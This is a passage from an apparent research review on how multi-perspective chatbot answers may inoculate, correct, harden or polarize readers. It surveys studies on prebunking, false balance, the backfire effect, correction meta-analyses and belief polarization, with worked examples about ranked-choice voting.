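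Stafford's remaining doubt is that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot after training, pooling them wouldn't remove it. The choice of items can affect results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that if the false items in a test look true at first and the true ones look doubtful, a general rise in suspicion can look like an improvement. The ratio of true to false items may matter too. In one earlier study, Bad News raised people's ratings of true items when half of the items were true, but not when most were false.

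*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another team's analysis of individual data from 30 experiments, reached the opposite conclusion, that inoculation made people stricter without improving their discrimination. It is less informative about inoculation than its total of 30,530 participants suggests, because most of them received another treatment or none. According to its supporting information, 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in the extended one received inoculation alone. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a test of climate messages, found a small gain from an inoculation that stressed accuracy (d of about 0.11), but the analysis was exploratory and the gain was limited to false statements in favour of delaying climate action.

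The evidence now favours some real improvement in judgment, at least on the kinds of headlines that Simchon and colleagues used in their experiments. It is unclear how far the improvement extends to other headlines, and independent researchers have mostly failed to find it. In *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, Altay and Pfänder set out a preregistered meta-analysis of individual data across many kinds of training. It would separate people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones from their general tendency to believe or doubt headlines, which is needed to resolve the dispute.

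### Warning readers about false balance

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested whether a warning could protect people from false balance. American participants read a mock news article in a format very close to a multi-perspective answer, in which climate scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Before the article, some participants read about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about what scientists thought. Others read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming, and others read both texts. A control group read none of this. Everyone then estimated the level of scientific agreement from 0 to 100%.

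| What people read | Perceived agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9 |
| Balanced article | 63.5 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0 |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1 |
| Warning and consensus statement, then article | 83.9 |

The warning removed the damage without naming any of the contrarians' arguments or mentioning the article. The consensus statement did far more, and adding the warning to it didn't help further. This suggests that when experts agree on a question, a chatbot should say so before it presents a contrary claim, and that explaining media tactics is a poor substitute.

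The warning also lowered trust in the contrarian scientists, which was probably deserved on this topic. But none of the 714 participants read the warning before an article about a question that really did divide scientists, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped people recognise false balance or made them suspicious of balance in general. If it did the latter, it would be a bad warning to attach to an answer about voting systems.

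A further experiment with 392 people came closer to checking for this kind of side effect. Cook and colleagues used a petition, signed by more than 31,000 people with science degrees, that denied a scientific consensus on warming. Most of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. Some participants read a warning that described an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians endorsed a cigarette brand. Perceived agreement among scientists averaged 54.5% in the control group, 44.5% after the petition, and 51.6% after the warning and the petition. It averaged 50.4% after the warning alone, about 4 points below the control group. That gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance, but a larger study should test it. The overall effects on perceived agreement were also uncertain. The results showed more clearly that the petition mainly affected strong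 supporters of free markets, and that the warning protected them.

### A feeble case against ranked-choice voting

A chatbot's answer can inoculate readers against an argument even if nobody intended it to. An answer that states an objection weakly and then rebuts it contains two of McGuire's three ingredients for inoculation, and there is little evidence that the third, threat, is necessary. Readers of such an answer should therefore be harder to persuade when they later meet the objection in its strong form. This prediction is an inference, because the experiments used essays, games and videos designed to build resistance, and none tested an ordinary AI answer.

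Here is a feeble statement of the case against ranked-choice voting, with a rebuttal:

"Critics say ranking candidates is too confusing. But people rank things all the time, and most voters who have used the system tell pollsters they found it easy."

And here is a strong one:

"Critics say that the system can eliminate the candidate with the broadest support. Suppose 40 voters rank the candidates A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and A then beats C by 65 to 35. Yet 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A, and 65 prefer B to C. Supporters reply that this seldom happens, and that the usual ballot would also have elected A."

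Both passages give an objection and a reply, and neither contains a false statement. But a reader of the feeble version concludes that the opponents' case is about confusion and has been answered. If the leaflet in autumn explains how candidate B lost, she has no reply to that argument, yet she may still dismiss it as another complaint from people who were wrong before. The finding that protection spreads to arguments nobody rebutted is good news when the later arguments are false, but here it would mean that rebutting the opponents' worst argument makes her more likely to reject their best one.

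The strong version would probably make readers more resistant too, because it includes a reply. But those readers would know what the argument is and how far the reply answers it. They could reasonably decide either that rare failures matter less than being able to vote for a minor candidate or that they matter more.

The effect may be smaller than the 11 points in the meta-analysis. The weak passage takes a few seconds to read, while the warning about the petition was 358 words long. In McGuire's experiments, inoculation protected beliefs that people already held, and someone who asks a chatbot about a voting system may not have a view yet, though Cook and colleagues cite evidence that inoculation works on people with different starting attitudes. The effect may also have faded by the time the leaflet arrives. But a user who asks related questions every week might get the same weak version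 of the opponents' case each time, and these repetitions could act as boosters.

The effect could even reverse. A reader who discovers that the answer left out the opponents' best argument may feel misled and give the leaflet extra weight. Similarly, the soldiers in the wartime experiment seemed to mind an omission more when a programme presented both sides.

Developers can fix the obvious cases before this is settled. A model may present a weak objection because it is common in the training data or easier to answer. One remedy is to ask informed opponents to pick the best statement of their case from several drafts. If the user asks whether the ballot is confusing, the model should answer that and then mention the stronger objection. For a discredited claim, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism, it is good for readers to resist later arguments for it, and the model can rebut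 the claim as people actually make it.

### An experiment that would test the prediction

A good test would vary only the statement of the opposing case. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of four answers about ranked-choice voting, each with the same supporting arguments and about the same length:

- supporting arguments only
- supporting arguments and the feeble objection with its rebuttal
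- supporting arguments and the strong objection with its reply
- supporting arguments and the strong objection with no reply

A control group would read about composting. Some participants would then go straight to the next stage, and the rest would return three weeks later, when the protection should have begun to fade.

In that stage, everyone would read short arguments about voting systems, presented as if from newspapers and campaigners, and rate how convincing each one was. Half would favour the reform and half would oppose it. Each half would contain equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, as judged beforehand by a panel drawn from both sides. This adapts signal detection to a question with no correct answer by testing whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, instead of true headlines from false ones. The arguments against the reform should include some that no version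 of the answer had mentioned.

Separating the two sides matters because suspicion can be selective. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish the general threshold for accepting information from "myside bias", the tendency to accept what fits one's own views. A feeble objection might raise the threshold only for arguments against the reform. Compared with the control group, readers of the feeble version would then show one of these patterns:

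| What the feeble version does | Strong arguments against | Weak arguments against | Arguments in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves judgment | No lower | Lower ratings | Weak ones rated lower |
| Creates distrust of one side | Lower ratings | Lower ratings | No lower |
| Creates general distrust | Lower ratings | Lower ratings | Lower ratings |

Inoculation theory gives most reason to fear that readers will come to distrust one side. To show that the weakness of the objection causes this distrust, researchers would also have to find that readers who saw the strong objection with its reply were better at telling strong opposing arguments from weak ones. They should also measure attitudes before and after the later arguments, since someone can call an argument convincing without changing their mind.

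The study would need a large sample. Inoculation had an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations over supportive messages, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups requires about 325 people per group. If a two-sentence objection in a chatbot's answer has half that effect, the study would need about 1,300 people per group at each delay, plus more to allow for those who don't come back. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but a company with millions of users could easily run the study with their consent.

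## Predicting whether readers will harden against opposing evidence

A multi-perspective answer shows most readers something that counts against what they already think. Fact-checkers and science communicators have long worried that showing people evidence against a false belief can strengthen the belief, which psychologists call a backfire effect. If this effect were common, a chatbot would sometimes do better to leave out the opposing evidence.

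### Worldview and familiarity

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a review of the research, describes two ways a correction could backfire. In a worldview backfire, the correction threatens something the person cares about, so they think up replies to defend their belief and end up with more arguments for it than they had before. In a familiarity backfire, the correction reinforces the falsehood by repeating it. For example, "Eating apricot seeds does not cure cancer" makes the link between apricot seeds and cancer more familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements as true.

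Repeating a claim makes it seem truer. This illusory truth effect is well established when nobody corrects the claim, but there is little evidence that it outweighs a clear correction. In the most cited study, a "myths and facts" flyer about the flu vaccine made readers less favourable to vaccination, but the study remains unpublished and a direct replication failed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes another failed replication, which retested people after a week and included a version that listed only the myths, labelled as myths. A backfire seems most plausible for claims that people have never heard before. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports a small backfire in a first experiment, but later tests mostly didn't find one.

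Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten studies in which repeating a misconception while correcting it did not significantly affect how much people updated their beliefs, so a chatbot can name the false claim it is correcting. But they advise keeping the claim and the correction together, since many people read only headlines. An AI answer with "Vaccines cause autism" as a bold heading and the correction three lines below could mislead someone who skims.

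### The Iraq weapons experiment

The fear of worldview backfire comes largely from two experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, they had 130 students at an American university read a mock news article about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, chosen at random, the article went on to describe an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived.

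Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected article agreed, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it.

This famous result comes from only 33 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 32-point rise runs from about 0 to 65 points. The statement was also an odd test of whether people had accepted the correction, because a conservative who learned that Iraq had no stockpiles when the troops arrived could still believe that Saddam had got rid of them in time.

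In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler ran three more corrections with 197 students and got a different result for each.

- Iraq: with a simpler article and a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons, the opposite of the first result.
- Tax cuts: the article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped raise government revenue, and the correction explained that revenue had fallen. Agreement with the claim among 60 conservatives was 36% without the correction and 67% with it.
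- Stem cells: the correction explained that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research but hadn't banned the research. It worked on moderates and conservatives and had no significant effect on liberals, the group most likely to believe in a ban.

The tax result is harder to attribute to chance than the first Iraq result. It didn't depend on whether the article was attributed to the *New York Times* or Fox News, so distrust of the outlet doesn't explain it either. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had stopped defending the Iraq claim because the war mattered less to them by 2006, or because the Bush administration had moved on to other justifications. They looked for a backfire among students who still called Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight of those students were conservatives, and the correction had no significant effect on them in either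 direction.

### Attempts to find it again

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran the largest replication. They chose polarising issues on which a backfire seemed most likely, including Iraq's weapons and the effect of tax cuts on revenue. Poynter (2016) reported an early version with 8,100 people and 36 issues, in which only the Iraq correction backfired. The published version (2019) covered five experiments, more than 10,000 people and 52 issues, and no correction backfired. *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Liberals and conservatives were somewhat harder to correct than moderates, but most corrections still worked on them.

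Wood and Porter tested factual beliefs. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for the same reaction in opinions more broadly. They ran three large survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and found no backlash even under conditions that should theoretically produce it. People's opinions moved in the direction of the information they received. A later list of errata corrects eight errors in the published article (Guess and Coppock, 2020) without changing that conclusion.

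Other teams have had similar results. In both experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, people believed false statements by Donald Trump less after reading explanations of why they were false. One researcher repeated a vaccine study by Nyhan and Reifler with the same methods and questions, but didn't find the backfire seen in the original.

Some studies have found that corrections backfire, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that these results come almost entirely from subgroups, and that the subgroup differs from study to study. In one study it was people worried about vaccine side effects, in another Republicans reading about climate change, and in a third politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. Chance alone would produce this pattern if researchers looked at enough groups. If a correction has no effect and a researcher tests 20 separate subgroups at the usual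 significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant backfire.

Nyhan no longer regards backfire as the main problem. In 2019, he, Reifler, Porter and Wood published a study of fact-checking that also found no backfire. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, Nyhan (2024) points to his article on why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions. Some psychologists still think the effect is real in special circumstances, and a rare effect is hard to rule out.

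### Not moving, moving less and moving the wrong way

People often use "backfire" for any correction that disappoints. Suppose that committed believers rate a false claim at 70 out of 100 on average, and would give the same rating later if nobody corrected it. Less committed readers start at 50 and fall to 38 after a correction. The believers could then respond in three ways:

- They stay at 70. The correction has failed with them.
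- They fall to 64. The correction has worked, but only half as well as it did with the other readers.
- They rise to 76. This is a backfire.

Only the rise to 76 is a reason to withhold the correction, and it may be a weak one. If nine readers in ten fall by 10 points and the tenth rises by 10, the average still falls by 8.

Corrections fail to fully correct a belief much more often than they backfire. People keep using a false claim in their reasoning after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Beliefs can also drift back toward their old level over the following weeks. For a developer who wants lasting effects, both are bigger concerns than backfire.

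### How a noisy question creates a backfire

Researchers often measure a belief with one question. The answers are noisy because people hesitate between two numbers, misread the scale or have never settled what they think. The usual check is test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions when nothing has happened in between to change their beliefs. Psychologists generally want a correlation of at least 0.70, but few studies of misinformation report test-retest reliability.

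Swire-Thompson and colleagues used simulated data to show how low reliability can make a correction appear to backfire. The effect can also be calculated directly. Suppose answers on a 0–100 scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25 before a correction lowers everyone's true belief by exactly 10 points, so that nobody truly backfires. With reliability ρ, the change between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of 25 × √(2(1 − ρ)), and people who first answered x give an average second answer of 50 + ρ(x − 50) − 10.

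| | Reliability 0.40 | Reliability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected people whose rating rises by 10 points or more | 23% | 7% |
| Uncorrected people whose rating rises by 10 points or more | 36% | 23% |
| Average change among corrected people who first answered 20 | 8 points up | 5.5 points down |
| Average change among uncorrected people who first answered 20 | 18 points up | 4.5 points up |

With the unreliable question, the correction seems to have backfired for nearly a quarter of the people who read it, and for the initial doubters on average. The doubters' belief ratings rise because of regression to the mean. Some of them answered 20 by chance, and their second answer is closer to what they usually think. The correction did not cause this rise, since ratings rose even more among doubters in the control group, who read no correction. In every comparison of averages, the correction still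 lowers belief by 10 points.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, that used 21 false statements, some important and some trivial. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 10 and did so again three weeks later. In the first experiment, about 13% of ratings rose by at least two points after a correction, compared with about 24% without one. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. No statement's rating rose more often with a correction than without one.

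The less reliable a statement's ratings were, the more often they rose after a correction (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 across the 21 statements). The importance of the topic, which should matter if the worldview theory is right, had no significant relation to how often ratings rose. The closest result to a backfire was for the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly made of meat, which was probably important to few of the American participants' worldviews. The exact correlations are uncertain with only 21 statements, and low reliability may partly reflect unformed opinions instead of bad questions, but neither would mean that ratings rose because people were defending cherished beliefs.

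The 2020 review also found that studies using a single question reported a backfire in 37% of cases, compared with 8% for studies that combined several questions. Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they measured each person only once, after the article. Their results are weak because they come from a single question put to a small subgroup, where a few noisy answers can change a percentage a lot.

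### The dispute over science corrections

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to show that corrections don't work on scientific topics. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) gives the meta-analysis's average effect across 75 studies as d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Several other papers that cite the meta-analysis give 0.19, with an interval that also includes zero. Butler and colleagues object that the average combined two different things.

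To illustrate the pooling with invented numbers, suppose people rate a false claim at 30 if they have never seen it, 60 if they have seen it, and 45 if they have seen it and then read a correction. The correction effect is the 15-point drop from 60 to 45. The persistence effect is the 15 points that remain above the original 30. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects.

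| Rating after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence, with minus sign | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no effect) | 0 | −30 | −15 |
| 50 | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| 45 | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| 30 (complete success) | 30 | 0 | 15 |

A pooled average of zero therefore means a correction removed about half of the damage. A correction that removed a third of it would have a negative average, which Chan and Albarracín's method counts as backfiring, even though everyone's belief moved toward the truth.

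Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling correction and persistence effects. They wanted to know how far corrections outweigh misinformation and what makes corrections more successful. Only 28% of the experiments reported both kinds of effect, so pooling let them use all the data. They also found signs of publication bias in both sets. Studies with weak correction effects seemed to be missing from one, and studies with weak persistence from the other. The pooled results looked more balanced, but two opposite biases can cancel out in a plot and still distort each set. Chan and Albarracín also dispute how often other researchers have misread the result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used it as evidence that science corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracín counted six.

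The two teams agree on more than their titles suggest. The correction effect by itself was d = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50), or about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. The missing studies may have inflated it somewhat, but the corrections clearly did not backfire. The effect is also much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 in *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an earlier meta-analysis of misinformation in general. The correction effect is the relevant measure for deciding whether to correct a false claim, and the persistence effect is the relevant one for deciding whether it is safe to let readers see the claim at all.

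### Chatbots that argue from values

Most of these experiments corrected a fact in a short text. A chatbot that argues about priorities over several rounds might provoke more resistance. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans rate from 1 to 8 how much the government should spend on defence, exchange messages with an OpenAI model at least six times, and then give a second rating. The researchers told the model to keep to accurate information and to argue for lower spending, argue for higher spending or stay neutral. They concluded that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them, and that backfire may be less rare in such conversations than in factual correction.

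Their own counts give little support to the second claim.

| Participants and chatbot | Wanted less spending afterwards | No change | Wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives, chatbot arguing for less | 23% | 43% | 34% |
| 35 conservatives, neutral chatbot | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| 62 liberals, chatbot arguing for more | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| 68 liberals, neutral chatbot | 13% | 74% | 13% |

Twelve conservatives moved away from the position of the chatbot that argued for cuts, compared with nine who did so after talking to the neutral chatbot. That difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 13 points fewer to 30 points more. Liberals showed no sign of a backfire. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot were no more likely to move away from its position than those who talked to the neutral one, and nearly three times as likely to move toward it.

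The paper nevertheless describes 32 of the 62 liberals as having backfired, although their ratings hadn't changed. Many had started at or near the bottom of the scale and couldn't have gone lower, so the scale couldn't show whether they had backfired. Wise and colleagues based the label partly on reading the conversations, some of which were heated. One liberal wrote that the discussion had "crystalized" an unchanged opinion. People may well leave an argument more certain of the same position, and a question about certainty would have detected that.

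The study has other weaknesses. It used one question on one topic, and 178 of the 514 recruits dropped out or failed to finish, perhaps including the most irritated. The counts combine slightly conservative people with extremely conservative ones, so they can't show whether extreme views made the difference. According to one passage, the 12 conservatives raised their preferred spending, but according to another, eight of them lowered it. The instructions for both persuasive chatbots drew on fiscal conservatism, so it is doubtful that conservatives rejected the argument for cuts because its values were foreign to them.

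The study is weak evidence of backfire and somewhat better evidence of ordinary persuasion, since the chatbot that argued for more spending shifted ratings compared with the neutral one. The much larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, also found substantial persuasion on average. A few participants may have moved the other way, but not enough to outweigh the rest.

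### Accepting a fact and keeping the opinion

A reader can accept every correction in an answer and still favour the same policy. This is sometimes stubbornness, but it is often rational, because an opinion usually rests on several considerations and a fact can change it only as much as that fact mattered to the opinion. For example, a supporter of ranked-choice voting might learn that the reform is less likely to raise turnout than she thought, and lower her estimate of that likelihood by 20 points. If turnout accounts for a tenth of her support, her support should fall by about 2 points, which few surveys could detect.

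Nyhan and Reifler's overview of research on facts and policy opinions shows mixed results. In one telephone survey, giving people facts about welfare had no effect on their views of welfare policy. In a later experiment, researchers asked students how much of the national budget went to welfare and how much should, then told them the true figure. The students' opinions did change, perhaps because they had just committed themselves to a number and could see how far off it was. In another study, facts about crime and foreign aid changed opinions, while correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants had little effect on their attitudes to immigration. Nyhan and Reifler point out that such results are hard to interpret unless researchers also check whether people believed the facts.

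In their second Iraq experiment, believing Iraq had the weapons was correlated with thinking the invasion was right at 0.54 among conservatives who read no correction, but only 0.10 among those who read it. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that some conservatives accepted the correction and supported the war on other grounds.

Because of this gap, correcting a false claim on one side of a multi-perspective answer is less likely to amount to covert campaigning than a developer might fear.

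### What a designer should expect

For most readers, fear of backfire is a poor reason to leave out a correction or an opposing argument. On a factual question, they will most likely move modestly toward the evidence, perhaps by 10 points on a 0–100 scale at first and less after some weeks. That figure comes mostly from studies of articles and short messages written by people, so applying it to AI answers is an inference.

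Readers who are strongly committed to one side will probably change their views less, and many won't change them at all. A few may argue with the chatbot or swear at it, as one conservative did in the defence experiment. The same answer may still help readers who are less sure. A model that guessed a user's politics and withheld unwelcome facts would be trying to prevent a hardening effect that researchers haven't reliably found in any group. It would also leave the people most likely to hold a false belief without the correction. Those people may trust the chatbot less for disagreeing with them, but that is a separate problem from hardening.

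Survey answers vary most over time among readers with no settled view. A company that tracks its users' opinions will therefore see many of them move in the "wrong" direction after any AI answer, and it should compare them with a control group before changing the model's behaviour.

Less is known about disagreements over values, where there may be no fact to correct. A real backfire is more plausible there, particularly when a chatbot keeps arguing at length. A balanced list of positions should carry less of this risk than one-sided advocacy because it gives readers less to argue against, but no study seems to have compared the two with enough committed partisans to be sure.

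## Predicting whether readers with different opinions will move apart

Research on backfire looks at people who receive evidence against their view. A multi-perspective answer also gives everybody some evidence for their view, so two camps could move apart even if nobody reacts against the opposing evidence. For example, this could happen if supporters of ranked-choice voting took the arguments for it more seriously and opponents took the arguments against it more seriously. The average rating across both groups might not change, even though the groups had moved apart.

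### Three ways to measure polarization

"Polarization" can mean a wider spread of opinions, a wider gap between two groups, or more dislike of the other side. The spread is the standard deviation of everyone's ratings. The gap is one group's average rating minus the other's. Political scientists call dislike of the other side affective polarization and often measure it by asking people to rate their feelings toward opponents from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong like).

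Take four readers who rate ranked-choice voting at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The first two oppose it and the other two support it.

| What happens | Ratings afterwards | Standard deviation | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 22.4 | 40 |
| Everyone rises by 5 | 25, 45, 65, 85 | 22.4 | 40 |
| Each camp moves 5 points toward its own side | 15, 35, 65, 85 | 26.9 | 50 |
| Each camp moves 5 points toward the other side | 25, 45, 55, 75 | 18.0 | 30 |
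| The moderates meet at 50 and the others move outward | 10, 50, 50, 90 | 28.3 | 40 |

A uniform shift changes neither the spread nor the gap. In the last row, the spread grows while the gap stays the same, so both are worth reporting.

Biased assimilation could produce the third row. Suppose an answer's supporting arguments would move an impartial reader up by 6 points and its opposing arguments would move that reader down by 6. Readers who give unwelcome arguments only a sixth of their weight will move 5 points toward their own side. Even an answer with only the supporting arguments could widen the gap from 40 to 45 points, because supporters would rise by 6 points and opponents by only 1.

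Dislike needs its own question, since two neighbours can be 60 points apart on a voting system and still get on well.

### The death penalty experiment

The fear that balanced information drives people apart goes back to *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. For each, the student first saw a card with the result, then a fuller account with data, criticisms and replies. All ratings below are on scales from −8 to 8.

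| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| How far has your view of the death penalty changed? (positive = more in favour) | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Both camps found the study that suited them more convincing, and both said that they had moved further toward their own side.

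In a less famous result, supporters and opponents reported moving in the same direction after reading only the card with the result. The card reporting deterrence moved supporters by 1.3 and opponents by 0.4, and the card reporting none moved them by −0.7 and −0.9. They diverged only after reading the details, which gave them something to find fault with.

The bigger problem is that the students estimated their own change. People can't easily observe their attitudes shifting, and someone who has just criticized an unwelcome study may feel surer and report a change that before-and-after ratings wouldn't show. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared before-and-after ratings has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded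 that genuine polarization happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They reserved the term for people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one. In their view, someone who moves from neutral to moderate has only worked out a position, although that also widens the spread of opinions.

The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock repeated it online with 118 people and got much the same result. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points toward the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away from it. But these 118 people were one group in a larger experiment that randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against deterrence. Comparing the groups showed that beliefs moved toward the evidence. Among liberals, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by 0.30 points on a 7-point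 scale, and each study against it lowered belief by 0.18. Among conservatives, the figures were 0.11 and 0.50. There were only 121 conservatives, and the 0.11 could be chance. Still, evidence against deterrence moved conservatives more than evidence for it, even though they believed in deterrence more than liberals did.

### Moving in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) generalised this kind of result, arguing that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction by about the same amount. An earlier version, Coppock's *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), drew on 20 survey experiments. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue just talk data* gives free school lunches as an example. If people learn that the lunches reduce the dropout rate, supporters and opponents of the policy can both come to favour it more, but they will still disagree.

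For a multi-perspective answer, this predicts the outcome in the second row of the table, or no movement if the two sides' arguments are equally strong. If this is right, information doesn't drive people apart, but sharing it won't by itself bring them together. In DeliberationBench, a test of how conversations with AI models change policy opinions, the partisan gap also did not shrink.

Readers in opposing camps who appear to move by about the same amount may still differ somewhat, because differences between camps are hard to detect. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap between camps takes about 3,100 people, four times as many as detecting a 5-point effect on everyone. Researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample and then subtract one estimate from the other, which combines the uncertainty of both.

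Supporters of the older view also replied that people defend attitudes most strongly when they care about them, and that researchers had picked the issues in most experiments. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) therefore asked each participant to name an issue they cared deeply about. OpenAI's GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that issue on the spot.

In their first experiment, 1,782 people read four arguments for their own position, four against it, or two of each. The mixed set is close to a balanced answer. People were harsher on arguments they disliked. They dismissed or disparaged about 25% of the arguments when all four opposed their view, and 9% when all four supported it. But how strongly they held their position differed by less than 0.03 points on a 7-point scale between the groups. A second experiment, with a week between the two ratings, also found no polarization.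 So readers can judge arguments unfairly without moving further apart.

These two experiments were poorly suited to detecting whether people became surer, since certainty in the first one averaged 97 out of 100 before anyone read anything. The later experiments used longer arguments, all against the participant's view, and the last two also used measures that left more room for scores to rise. A passionate but civil paragraph weakened people's positions by half a point on the 7-point scale. Then Velez and Liu told the model to attack what the participant had said. One supporter of free college read that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". People who read such attacks became more willing to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it, by a little under 0.2 points on each scale. In a final experiment, a civil argument made people less willing to defend their view. A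 hostile argument again made people's positions more extreme but did not make people more willing to defend those positions, so the polarizing effect of hostility is only partly consistent.

A chatbot seldom insults its users, but it may repeat insults when it reports what each side thinks. "Critics call the reform a scheme to rig elections" accurately reports what some critics say, but a supporter may react to it as an attack. "Critics worry that the reform favours some parties" gives the same objection in less hostile terms. The idea that this wording matters in an AI answer is an inference from experiments on direct attacks.

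### When it is reasonable to diverge

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that two people can read the same evidence and move in opposite directions without either of them reasoning badly. People who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can diverge if they hold different background beliefs.

Suppose an answer mentions that the county elections office has endorsed ranked-choice voting. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that the system would serve the city's voters well, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. They agree that an honest office would endorse a good system with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. They also agree that a self-serving office, which wants to protect the people now in power, would endorse a good system with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.8. But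 Ana is 90% sure that this office is honest, and Ben is 90% sure that it is self-serving.

Bayes' rule tells each of them how to update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the endorsement if the system is good ÷ probability of the endorsement if it is bad).

For Ana, the probability of an endorsement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the system is good, and 0.26 if it is bad. The endorsement raises her odds that the system is good from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.74/0.26 ≈ 4.3, a probability of 81%. For Ben the two probabilities are swapped, so his probability that the system is good falls from 40% to 19%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 62, even though both reasoned correctly. If they had agreed about the office, Bayes' rule would have moved both the same way, however far apart they started.

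The Stanford students may have had similar reasons. A student who knew of several studies that found a deterrent effect had some grounds for suspecting one that found none. But wishful thinking would produce the same ratings, and researchers can't distinguish it from sound reasoning without measuring the students' background beliefs.

An answer can reduce this kind of divergence by explaining how the elections office reached its recommendation and whether the office stands to gain from it. Ana and Ben may then agree more about the office, and so about how much its endorsement should count. If the answer only lists endorsements, each reader is left to fill in the background.

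Party labels are the most obvious case, since readers who see "Republicans say" or "Democrats say" know who to trust before they reach the argument. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) reminded some of their 12,960 American participants of an economic or cultural conflict without giving them any news about it. Among those participants, disagreement on a range of political issues rose by between 8% and 35%, which the researchers attribute partly to people thinking in group stereotypes. Applying this to AI answers is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 study in which persuasive messages worked about as well on people who had learned that their own party's leader disagreed as on people who hadn't. The two results are compatible, since a label could remind readers which side they are on without making the argument less persuasive.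 Unless the user has asked where the parties stand, "supporters" and "opponents" are safer words.

### AI systems that show both sides

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two balanced formats. One was a search engine that lists short extracts for and against a proposal side by side. In the other, GPT-4 played several characters with different professions who debated the question in turns, and users could add or replace characters. Forty students explored four topics with each system while an eye tracker recorded what they read. The researchers could analyse data from 39 of them.

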